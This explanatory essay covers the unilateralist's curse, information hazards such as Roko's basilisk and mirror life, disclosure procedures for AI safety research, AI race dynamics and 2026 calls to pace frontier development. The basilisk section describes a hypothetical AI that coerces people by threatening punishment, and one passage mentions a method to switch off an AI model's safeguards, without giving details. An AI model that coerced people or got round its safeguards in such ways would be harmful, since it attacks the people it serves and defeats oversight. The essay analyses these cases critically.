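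The calculation also assumes that the researchers make errors independently. If all 20 always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrongful publication would be only 5%.

Bostrom and colleagues give several historical examples. In 1859 Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Plenty of other people could have done the same, but it took only one, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. A less clear case is from the late 1970s, when perhaps four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked and all kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that secrecy let a small security elite control nuclear policy. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether that was a mistake.

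Letting any member of the group veto publication leads to the opposite error. If each of the 20 researchers has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a useful idea, the chance that at least one objects is again 64%, so the group will suppress most of its good work. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. A research community can create a veto unintentionally if authors drop a paper whenever one respected colleague calls it hazardous.

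The table compares these two rules with some in between, assuming that each of the 20 people is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful idea gets out | Chance that a useful idea stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person can publish | 64% | Almost zero |
| Two people must agree to publish | 26% | Almost zero |
| Three people must agree to publish | 8% | Almost zero |
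| More than half must agree to publish | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| Any one person can veto | Almost zero | 64% |

Majority voting looks nearly perfect here only because the errors are independent. If there is a 3% chance that all the voters share a mistaken assumption, the vote will go wrong at least 3% of the time, however many people take part. Rules that require two or three people to agree are perhaps more useful in practice. A researcher who can't organise a vote can usually find a colleague or two to ask, and the figures already allow for someone who keeps asking until another person says yes.

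### Talking, deferring and voting

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who act for the common good should become less willing to act alone, enough to cancel the group's bias. They suggest several ways to do this, each of which works only in some circumstances.

The most natural option is to talk first. If the 20 researchers share what they know, the optimist may learn why the others are worried, or persuade them that they needn't be. But people often don't know who else has had the same idea, and a researcher who contacts strangers to find out may spread the hazard. The researchers may also still disagree after a full discussion, and discussion may make cautious people more cautious, an effect known as group polarization.

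A person can also allow for the curse without talking to anyone. Before publishing, they should ask what it would mean if they were the only one who wanted to. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case where the true value of an initiative varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and each person's estimate contains an error of the same typical size. If only one person can act, they should do so whenever their estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four people the threshold rises to 1.

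As Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge, few people could do this calculation for a real decision, because they would need to know how many others could act and to express every consequence as a single number. A rougher version is still useful. Someone who knows that many colleagues have had the same idea and kept it quiet should want a stronger reason to publish. But silence is only weak evidence against publishing if the others may never have had the idea, and a researcher often can't tell whether they did.

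Deferring to the group's decision makes fewer demands on people's beliefs. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". A researcher can still think the group is wrong and argue for publication, but cannot publish alone. Almost any agreed decision-maker would remove the bias, even one chosen for being the tallest in the group, but the group would then have no protection against that person's mistakes.

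Existing laws and institutions are a more plausible way to make these decisions. After two studies that some people thought could help weapon-makers, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse. However, national rules can recreate the same problem between countries. If 20 countries each decide whether to allow a risky project, the most optimistic one can let it go ahead even if the other 19 refuse.

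If there is no suitable institution, the group can vote, as long as its members can find one another and agree on who may vote. Limiting the vote to people who could carry out the project may bias it, because those who thought the project was a bad idea may never have acquired the skills or equipment. Such a vote also leaves out everyone else who would bear the consequences. When a real vote isn't possible, a person can imagine one and act only if they expect a majority to approve. This fails if they overestimate how many people agree with them, though it should still restrain someone who knows they are unusually optimistic.

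The main objection to conformity is that it would have prevented a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers and revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the people with access to those documents presumably thought that nobody should leak them, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, stresses that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle.

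Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than unsuccessful ones. They add that past scholars were often far too deferential, so a bias towards acting alone may have helped correct this larger bias towards deference. Scientists today win prizes for being first, so that correction may no longer be needed.

This reply is reasonable, but it makes the principle depend on how conformist a group already is, which is hard to measure. Ellsberg's case also differs from that of a scientist with a dangerous recipe. His colleagues all worked for the government whose failures the documents exposed, so they shared a reason to prefer silence. The principle seems most convincing when the people who could act are independent of one another, have no common interest in secrecy, and can't reverse the result.

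### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, the rationalist community's main forum. He imagined a future superintelligent AI that is otherwise benevolent but punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help create it. The AI would do this so that people in the present would foresee the punishment and help. Someone who had never heard of the idea would have nothing to fear, so reading the post was supposed to put the reader in danger. People later named the idea Roko's basilisk, after a mythical creature that kills with a look.

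A serious weakness in the argument is that once such an AI existed, punishing people couldn't change whether they had helped. The threat could work only if people today could predict the AI's decisions in detail and the AI had reason to follow through. *Roko's Basilisk*, an Alignment Forum article, explains that some decision theories let agents cooperate based on such predictions, without communicating. It adds that blackmail would also require a great deal of shared information and trust, which don't seem to exist here. People who ignore such threats also give the AI no reason to make them.

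Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, responded angrily. His reply, quoted in IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk*, included a passage about one person at the Singularity Institute, his research organisation, who had terrible nightmares about such a punishment. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and told him, in capital letters, that thinking about such blackmail in detail was the only thing that could give an AI a motive to carry it out. He then deleted the post and banned discussion of the subject, under a general policy against spreading possible information hazards. The ban lasted about five years.

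*Roko's Basilisk* acknowledges that banning discussion of the basilisk had the opposite of the intended effect, because other websites began to discuss it. In *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama* (2022), a LessWrong user recalls that one of these sites, RationalWiki, ranked so high in Google's results that anyone who looked up LessWrong would find the story. Journalists who wrote about the community then repeated it.

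The ban also made the argument look more important than it was. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* notes that people who write about the affair often overlook that most LessWrong users never accepted Roko's reasoning. An outsider could easily have assumed that they did, since people don't usually ban an argument they consider silly. Because members couldn't discuss the idea on the site, they had nowhere obvious to publish a clear refutation. One user complained in *Todays xkcd*, a later LessWrong thread, that the official position was buried in comments with long chains of references.

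Yudkowsky said on Reddit in 2014 that he had never thought Roko's argument was correct. He saw no reason to spread it because he thought it resembled a wider class of ideas that might harm people who thought about them and could benefit nobody. He also admitted that deleting the post had been a mistake. Users in the LessWrong thread gave him credit for admitting this, and one thought he should have treated the post as a "teaching moment".

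His original reasoning had some merit, because even a tiny chance of harm is a reason not to repeat an idea that has no benefit. But he weighed only the harm and benefit of discussing the idea, and left out the effect of banning it. This is easy to see in hindsight, and nobody knows how well known the idea would have become without a ban, since a story about a vengeful AI would probably have appealed to journalists anyway. Later accounts also suggest that reports of panic among readers were exaggerated. A calm reply explaining the flaw in the idea would have taken little effort, and would have helped the few frightened readers more than silence did.

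### Mirror life

Biologists took a slower approach to a much more serious worry. Mirror life is hypothetical life built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. Some researchers had hoped to create a mirror bacterium, partly out of curiosity. Then several of them began to fear that one could spread without the natural checks on ordinary bacteria, with catastrophic results for people, animals and plants.

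The scientists who were worried about mirror bacteria first checked the fear privately with specialists in fields such as immunology, ecology and evolutionary biology, who were well placed to find a mistake. In December 2024, 38 scientists published their conclusions in *Science* as *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala et al., 2024), along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They wrote that they had at first been sceptical of the danger but had become deeply concerned. They thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody create one unless compelling new evidence showed that it would be safe. They did not want to stop research on individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines.

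Publishing made sense partly because the immediate danger came from well-meaning scientists who might build the organism without knowing the risk, and secrecy would have left them unaware of it. Nobody would be able to build it for a long time, which also made the publicity less likely to help someone with bad intentions. If the hazard had already been within reach of many people, publishing could have been a serious mistake.

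The authors then tried to involve the rest of the field. Scientists, funders and policy specialists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss the risks of mirror life and possible limits on research. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* included mirror life in its Doomsday Clock statement and said that the international community still had no plan to deal with it.

Some scientists disagree with the warning or with the research limits it might lead to. The biochemist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes large mirror-image molecules, argued in *Mirror of the unknown* (2025) that a complete mirror organism is still very far off and that fear of it should not stop useful molecular research. Even people who would ban making the organism disagree about how far research should be allowed to go. Stopping it early might block valuable medicines, while stopping it late might leave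 only a short step to the organism itself.

The process doesn't prove that the fear is correct. The organisers chose which sceptics to consult, and anyone who remained unconvinced probably wouldn't have signed the paper. Agreement among its 38 authors is therefore weaker evidence than 38 separate investigations would be. But the technical report lets other scientists look for errors, and Zhu could publish his disagreement in a leading journal. Readers of LessWrong didn't have that opportunity while the ban lasted.

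### What secrecy costs

The most direct drawback of secrecy is that fewer people look for mistakes. Suppose a paper contains a serious flaw, and each qualified reader has a 20% chance of noticing it. With three readers, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With ten it is 89%, and with 30 it is 99.9%. If each reader also has a 1% chance of leaking the paper, the chance of a leak is 3% with three readers, 10% with ten and 26% with 30. These figures are invented, but authors may similarly gain a lot by showing a hazardous paper to ten people instead of three, and much less by adding another 20.

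Secrecy also makes groups repeat one another's work. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares announced that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the new name of Yudkowsky's organisation, would keep most of its results private by default. MIRI worried that some discoveries might speed up the development of dangerous AI. It also wanted its researchers to think without having to consider whether each idea was safe to publish. In *2020 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI reported that the research had made only limited progress and that it was looking for other approaches.

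Much research fails, so this doesn't show that the policy was to blame. But when a failure is kept private, it can't save other people from trying the same thing. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether a critic would have found the problem sooner. Potential donors had to judge the private work mainly by the reputation of the people doing it, when they most needed independent evidence.

Groups that say they can't share their reasoning lose trust, sometimes deservedly. Bostrom notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that access to secrets gives insiders status and power, which gives them a reason to see publication as dangerous. Secrecy also helps groups with weak arguments, because outsiders can't find the flaws.

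An outsider can learn something from a claim even when the evidence for it is secret. Suppose a group would announce a hidden danger 90% of the time if it were real, and 30% of the time if it weren't. The announcement has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it should raise a listener's credence from 1% to about 3%. If the group would announce the danger 90% of the time in either case, their credence should stay at 1%. A group that wants people to believe its private warnings therefore needs to show outsiders a record of investigating fears and sometimes rejecting them.

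In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) worry that people could fail to deal with an existential threat from AI because they can no longer discuss it properly. If researchers come to see any exchange about safety as a possible information hazard, they may stop working together on safety. Too many unreasonable alarms could also harm discussion by making the subject seem inflammatory. Critch and Krueger also fear that the issue will become tied to political parties or science fiction.

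They offer this as a possible scenario and don't measure how often it happens. As a precaution, they suggest monitoring whether AI researchers feel able to express their honest views to one another and to the public. That would be useful for other threats too, because when everyone in a field stays quiet, outsiders can mistake the silence for agreement.

Complete openness also has drawbacks. In a study Bostrom cites, members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee appeared to voice less dissent after the committee began publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings. People may need some privacy to test a half-formed fear or admit a doubt. The mirror-life scientists had that privacy at first and published their reasoning later, which avoids most of the harms of permanent secrecy.

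### Who decides, and how?

The remaining difficulty is that researchers usually decide informally whether their own work is too dangerous to publish. Navaie proposes a formal procedure, as part of a wider code for AI safety research, that begins with a scale of four disclosure levels.

| Level | What the researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data where the law allows, the method of evaluation, overall results and a summary of the uncertainties |
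| L1: public with redactions | The same material without sensitive parts such as attack details, plus a recorded reason for removing them |
| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to vetted outsiders who agree to handle it responsibly |
| L3: delayed release | A notice that the material exists and why it is restricted, followed by the material itself once the risk has fallen or a defence exists |

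Suppose a team discovers a way to switch off the safeguards of a widely used AI model. At L0 it would publish everything. At L1 it would report how often the method works but leave out the instructions. At L2 it would also give the instructions to approved testers, who could check the result. At L3 it would announce that it had found a weakness and publish the details after the developer fixed it.

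The ladder separates the evidence for a claim from the means of causing harm. Navaie compares this with drug companies, which publish trial plans and data on side effects without revealing how they make the drug. The separation works well for data hazards but less well for idea hazards, where even a notice that something exists may reveal too much.

If the team wants to restrict anything, it must go through the following steps.

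1. **It convenes a committee.** The members are the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and at least one outside expert in the subject. If the relevant knowledge is a company secret, the company's own safety team can replace the outside expert. Even then, a claim that some method reduces catastrophic risk needs a named external reviewer. A claim used to justify releasing an AI system or making a policy decision must go to a permanent body that keeps minutes, similar to the boards that review experiments on human subjects.

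2. **The committee completes and signs a five-part form.** It states who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale; how plausible and how severe the harm is; whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it; which level of the ladder applies; and when, or under what condition, the committee will reconsider. If any part is missing, that is a reason to refuse the restriction.

3. **It makes a public log entry.** The entry gives the level, the review date, the kinds of material withheld and the names of the members who signed. The sensitive material stays private.

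4. **Other people can challenge the decision.** They can argue that the restriction is too broad, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the review date has passed. A new committee then considers the case, and at least half of its members must not have taken part in the first decision.

5. **The members answer for the decision by name.** The publication identifies them, so critics know whom to question. For the most consequential claims, the chair also attests that the committee completed the form in good faith.

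The procedure makes openness the default, since people who want secrecy have to justify it and then justify it again later. That should make it harder to hide a weak claim behind a vague warning. The procedure also requires outside members, so at least one person with less to gain can object.

Under the code, the lead researcher helps judge their own case, and a company can choose reviewers who are likely to agree with it. The public log may also create an attention hazard by listing the kinds of material that someone thought worth hiding. Navaie thinks a minimal entry can avoid this. That seems right for a set of computer instructions, but doubtful for a simple idea that a capable reader could reconstruct. Navaie also says the code as a whole is still an unproven proposal. A small trial tested whether different people could apply its scoring system to published papers, but did not test the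 committees.

Separate committees reduce the unilateralist's curse but don't remove it. Suppose 20 laboratories have the same hazardous result, and each has a three-member committee that decides by majority. If each member has an independent 5% chance of wrongly favouring release, each committee has about a 0.7% chance of making that mistake. The chance that at least one laboratory releases the result is then about 14%, compared with 64% if a single person decided at each. If half of the laboratories use committees and the rest leave the decision to one person, the chance is about 44%.

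## When does fear of a rival crowd out cooperation?

Laboratories that decide separately can release a hazardous result even when they all mean well. Rivals have a harder problem, because each must also guess what the other is doing in secret. A government that suspects a rival of building a decisive weapon may start a crash programme of its own. If the rival notices, it has a good reason to start one too, even if it had none before. The first government will take this as proof that its suspicion was right, and may never learn that its programme provoked the response. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other's reaction leaves both worse off.

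### A test for joining a race

Suppose a government must decide whether to sprint, meaning to develop a dangerous technology as fast as it can. Let q be the probability that its rival is sprinting. If the rival is, sprinting brings a gain of B compared with holding back. If the rival isn't, sprinting does harm D, because it brings the danger forward for no reason. The expected gain is q × B − (1 − q) × D, which is positive only when

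q > D/(B + D).

With B = 2 and D = 3, the threshold is 3/5, or 60%. The threshold is much lower if losing would be a disaster and a needless sprint would do little harm. When B is nine times D, for example, it is 10%.

The most important thing the test leaves out is that sprinting can change q. Suppose a government loses nothing if both sides hold back, 3 if it sprints alone, 8 if the rival sprints alone and 6 if both do. B is still 2 and D is still 3. The government thinks there is a 65% chance that the rival is sprinting, which is above the 60% threshold. But if its own sprint would raise that chance to 95%, its expected loss from sprinting is

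(0.95 × 6) + (0.05 × 3) = 5.85,

compared with 0.65 × 8 = 5.2 from holding back. It should now sprint only if q is above about 73%. The effect can also work the other way. If a sprint would discourage a weaker rival, so that the chance of the rival sprinting fell to 30%, the threshold would be about 49%.

The government could also try to find out whether the rival is sprinting. By the simple test, sprinting at q = 65% is worth only 0.25 on average. A government that knew would sprint only when the rival was sprinting, which is worth 0.65 × 2 = 1.3 on average. Finding out therefore adds 1.05, about four times the value of sprinting without knowing, provided the answer comes in time to use it.

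### The German bomb and the missile gap

*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) argues that the United States has sprinted at least twice because of a mistaken belief about a rival. Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, kept the idea secret for six years. But German scientists were the first to split a heavy atom, and Szilard feared what Hitler would do with a bomb. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American atomic programme. Roosevelt approved one in October 1941, and spending on the Manhattan Project reached 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year.

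According to Belfield, Hitler decided against a comparable programme in June 1942. German physicists and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Arms factories needed the workers and raw materials. Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading scientist, also couldn't guarantee that fission would not ignite the atmosphere. The historian Mark Walker puts the turning point a few months earlier, when the German army concluded that nuclear weapons would not decide the war and gave up control of the research. Small-scale work continued, but on either account Germany had given up on a large programme before the Americans spent most of their money.

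The physicist Joseph Rotblat learned this in late 1944, while he was working on the bomb at Los Alamos, and asked to leave. According to Belfield, who follows Daniel Ellsberg's account, he was the only scientist to resign over the news, and officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why. Rotblat recalled in 1985 that he had also reasoned more simply that if the Americans were taking so long, the Germans were unlikely to get there first. A commenter on Belfield's essay points out that everyone else at Los Alamos could have drawn the same conclusion. The original reason for their work had gone, though some of them may have had a new reason to stay because the war with Japan was not over.

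Ellsberg had himself taken part in a mistaken race. Long before he leaked the Pentagon Papers, he was an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. In November the Gaither Report, written for President Eisenhower, warned of a "missile gap". By the summer of 1958, the Air Force and the CIA thought the Soviets would almost certainly have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers before they could take off. Ellsberg worked 70-hour weeks on the problem. He and a colleague, both in their late twenties, did not join RAND's generous pension scheme because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect it.

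The Soviet leadership had decided against a large build-up in 1958. Ellsberg remembered a secret estimate from 1961 that gave the Soviets four ICBMs, against about 40 American ones. The intelligence estimate of September 1961, since declassified, gives a higher range of 10 to 25 launchers, still a small fraction of what the Air Force had feared. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was partly to blame for the overestimate, because he had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

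Belfield argues that the sprint then made the Cold War more dangerous. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, a senior American official, revealed in a speech that the United States knew it was ahead. Belfield thinks this humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. He also treats the largest nuclear test in history, on 30 October, as a response to the speech, but Khrushchev had announced the test on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke.

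Both cases are better examples of mistaken fear than of self-fulfilling fear. Germany never responded to the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union did, with the help of spies, but Stalin might well have wanted a bomb anyway. The missile case is closer to a self-fulfilling fear, since the Soviets began their own build-up about five years after the Americans. Belfield thinks the two sprints brought the atomic bomb forward by perhaps a decade and large ICBM forces by about five years. Nobody can check these estimates, because they are guesses about what would have happened without the sprints.

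### Were the sprints unreasonable?

Two chosen cases can't show that people usually overestimate their rivals. Belfield himself mentions that American officials underestimated the Soviets, who built an atomic bomb in four years rather than the expected decade. When a commenter pressed him, he agreed that his essay could not establish a pattern. He wanted to give readers a memorable example so that anyone about to join a race would first check that the race exists.

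Another commenter asked whether the United States and Germany were in a real contest until 1942. Belfield replied that they were to some extent, but neither was sprinting, because Roosevelt did not approve serious funding until October 1941. That describes the spending fairly, but it would have been little help to Szilard in 1939, who had to judge what Germany might do over the next several years.

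The more difficult objection is that if the physicists had held back and Hitler had obtained the bomb, the result could have been far worse than an unnecessary American programme. Belfield accepts this, and says their decision was arguably right given what they knew. He replies that better information in 1942 or 1957 would have been extremely valuable, and that the build-ups continued even after the information arrived.

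The sprint test supports both sides of this exchange. During the war against Hitler, B was so much larger than D that even a 10% or 20% chance of a German sprint could justify an American one, and the physicists had good reason to think the chance was at least that high. By the end of 1944, that chance was close to zero. The case therefore supports checking repeatedly more than it supports never starting. Repeated checks are difficult for an organisation that has already hired thousands of people for the sprint, and secrecy made them harder. Officials classified the 1961 missile estimate above top secret, so most people who believed in the missile gap could not learn that it was imaginary.

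Belfield worries that AI researchers will make the same mistake. He imagines them deciding that a rival has a better than 10% chance of building artificial general intelligence first, and then backing a sprint that costs about $84 billion a year. By the simple test, a 10% chance of a rival sprint would justify sprinting only if the gain from matching it was more than nine times the harm of sprinting when no rival did.

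### When winning is no prize

Many people at AI companies would reply that the race is real this time, and that a careful developer that stops will only leave the technology to a reckless one. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* applies the argument to countries and holds that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules for everyone else.

The same reasoning can weaken a company's promises. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy makes sense for one company that thinks its rivals are less careful. But if every company adopted it, none would pause in a close race, when they would have the least time to fix a problem.

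Katja Grace, who has studied AI's future for many years, questions whether winning is worth anything in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace 2026). Her argument concerns B, whereas Belfield's concerned q. She distinguishes what people are doing from what it is in their interest to do. Champions may be playing chess very hard, but if all the prizes are for checkers, they aren't in a chess tournament in the sense that matters. She compares AI companies to cities, each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through its gates. The horses may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city gains nothing by being the first to let the soldiers in.

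In an ordinary arms race, one side can hope to win. Grace wrote in an earlier essay for TIME that the winner of an AI arms race may be advanced AI itself. If that is right, B is negative, and even certainty that a rival is sprinting would not justify joining in.

A careful developer might answer that someone will build the technology anyway, so it is better if the careful one gets there first. Whether that works depends on how the rival reacts. Suppose a reckless company, left alone, would build a system with a 25% chance of catastrophe. A careful company that sprints has an even chance of finishing first, and its hurried system would carry a 20% chance. If the reckless company takes no notice, the average risk falls to 22.5%. If it cuts corners to keep up and its own risk rises to 35%, the average is

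(0.5 × 20%) + (0.5 × 35%) = 27.5%.

The world is then in more danger than if the careful company had stayed out, even though that company really was more careful than its rival.

Grace's argument doesn't establish that B is negative. If the companies can make their systems safe at full speed, the horse may contain treasure, and a country that falls behind could lose a great deal. But she is right that a rival's haste is not evidence of what is inside. She also objects that people often go on to assume everyone else is committed to racing, and so never try to persuade them to stop. Grace (2022) had already argued against this kind of resignation in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, noting that people who feared a doom machine tended to think about building a better one first, and gave too little thought to not building it.

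Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that countries have sometimes raced for specific weapons in wartime, but that most technologies don't work this way. For example, nobody bases American car policy on beating China in a car race. AI could turn out to be more like a weapon than a car, especially if it can improve itself quickly, but that needs a separate argument.

### The calls for a slower pace

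In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, a more modest request than asking for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

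Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The sprint test describes a different game, because a needless sprint does harm, so each side prefers to hold back if it can be sure the other will. Good information may be enough to stop that kind of race. It isn't enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that knows its rival has slowed down will take the rival's customers. The prisoner's dilemma may fit AI companies well, since they keep the profits from going faster while most of the danger falls on other people. If so, they would need rules that someone can enforce.

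In September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, reported that competition, profit and opposition from President Trump stood in the way of a coordinated slowdown.

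In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company will also wait 14 days after training a new model before using it to research the capabilities of the next one. Amodei wants a law requiring waits of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, with an exception for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants a law because one company that ignored a voluntary scheme could endanger everyone.

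A few hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). According to the same report, Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its delay, which will make up for some of the lost time. A six-week delay is a concrete step, but it is short enough that a company could take it without losing its position among rivals. Anthropic had also raised $81.3 billion on the stock market less than two weeks earlier, so it could afford the delay.

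Governments have moved more slowly. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to the official texts (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

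Neither government has agreed to limit the pace of development. At the same summit, Trump told other leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (*Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, The Daily Jagran, 2026). The two countries also still disagree over American limits on the sale of advanced chips.

### Would a slower leader lose?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that much of China's speed in AI comes from following closely behind American companies. Chinese companies can train on the outputs of American models, copy proven methods, and read American research. By this estimate, China is about six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind without such help. American opponents of a slowdown often assume that China would continue at the same speed and take the lead. But if American companies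 held new models back for another six months, their Chinese rivals would lose roughly six months of material to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Restricting American companies' computing power would shrink the lead more, though it probably wouldn't eliminate it.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, make a similar case for starting with domestic rules, adding that slower American progress would leave China with less to steal. If they are right, an American sprint also speeds up China, and is partly responsible for the Chinese progress that Americans fear. The estimates are uncertain, however, and they cover companies that follow because it is cheap. A Chinese government that saw a chance to overtake might fund a sprint it had not previously thought worthwhile.

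Anthropic's own account of the contest also weakens the case for hurrying. Anthropic says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, the most important ingredient for advanced AI. A country with a large lead can give up some of it to work on safety and still be ahead.

### How rivals could check each other

A promise to slow down is of little use if the other side can't tell whether it is being kept. In 1969 President Nixon announced the end of the American biological weapons programme, and the government destroyed its stocks. In 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons, but the Soviet Union assumed that the Americans would cheat. According to Belfield, this was partly why the Soviet Union broke the treaty and built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

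Even imperfect inspections can reduce this kind of suspicion. Suppose an inspection detects a secret sprint 90% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time. A government that was 90% sure its rival was sprinting should lower its credence to

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 50%

after a clean result, which is below the 60% threshold. A second clean result would bring it down to 10%, provided the two inspections did not rely on the same records.

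Amodei's embedded evaluators are the most developed proposal for companies. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators could see whether a company was training a model it had promised to delay, and report this without publishing its trade secrets. But Mowshowitz (2026) says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them everything "employee-like access" suggests, because they still want to protect their intellectual property. He also worries that a company could satisfy a legal requirement for risk reports without being candid in them.

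Companies would also need to agree on what to measure. Pachocki has suggested scoring how well a model predicts the next piece of text and setting a limit that no company would pass until its safety monitoring had caught up, according to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026). Scores are easy to compare, but Pachocki concedes that they don't directly track the tasks people care about. Better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score, so a company could stay within the limit and still race to improve its models.

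China and the United States are unlikely to let each other's inspectors work inside their leading laboratories, but they can still learn a lot from outside. Belfield suggests tracking where large computing centres are and how companies use them, what governments spend, and whether leading researchers suddenly stop publishing. Satellites helped settle the argument about Soviet missiles because missile sites are hard to hide. Similarly, outside monitoring is more likely to reveal a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project than an improved training method, which is easier to hide.

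The new incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, though it can't show how fast either country is moving. If AI agents like those that hacked Hugging Face attacked a Chinese power station, Beijing might reasonably take it for an act of war, and a prompt, believable explanation could matter a great deal. Sharing test methods is also useful to both sides, since each is safer if the other's systems stay under control, and a method for finding dangerous behaviour reveals little about how to build a stronger model.

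Informal contact between experts can also help, though perhaps not quickly. Around 1960 a joint seminar at Harvard and MIT produced much of the early thinking on arms control. Many of its members later entered government, and some contributed to the first nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1972.

Rivals can also say what would change their minds. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to state whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company took part. If Amodei said yes, his objection would be that he doesn't trust others to comply, which better inspections could help to address. If he said no, other companies and governments would know that verification alone would not persuade him to stop.

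## Do forecasting contests and structured disputes improve judgement?

People who disagree about a distant threat rarely say in advance what would change their minds, and usually nobody records who turned out to be right. Forecasting researchers have tried to fix both problems. In a forecasting tournament, they collect probabilities for precisely worded questions and score them once the answers are known. In an adversarial collaboration, people on opposite sides of a dispute work together to identify why they disagree and what would settle it. Either method might reduce disagreement, make forecasts more accurate, or just leave a record that others can check. The records have been good so far, but the participants' disagreements have hardly narrowed.

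### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest contest about human extinction ran from June to October 2022. The organisers put 172 questions about nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and AI to 169 people. The paper on the contest reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverses these figures. The experts included well-published AI researchers, graduate students in synthetic biology and people who study existential risk in general.

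The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage the organisers mixed the two groups, and in the fourth each team saw another team's reasoning and could revise its forecasts again. This order was sensible because it recorded each person's view before they could copy anyone else's.

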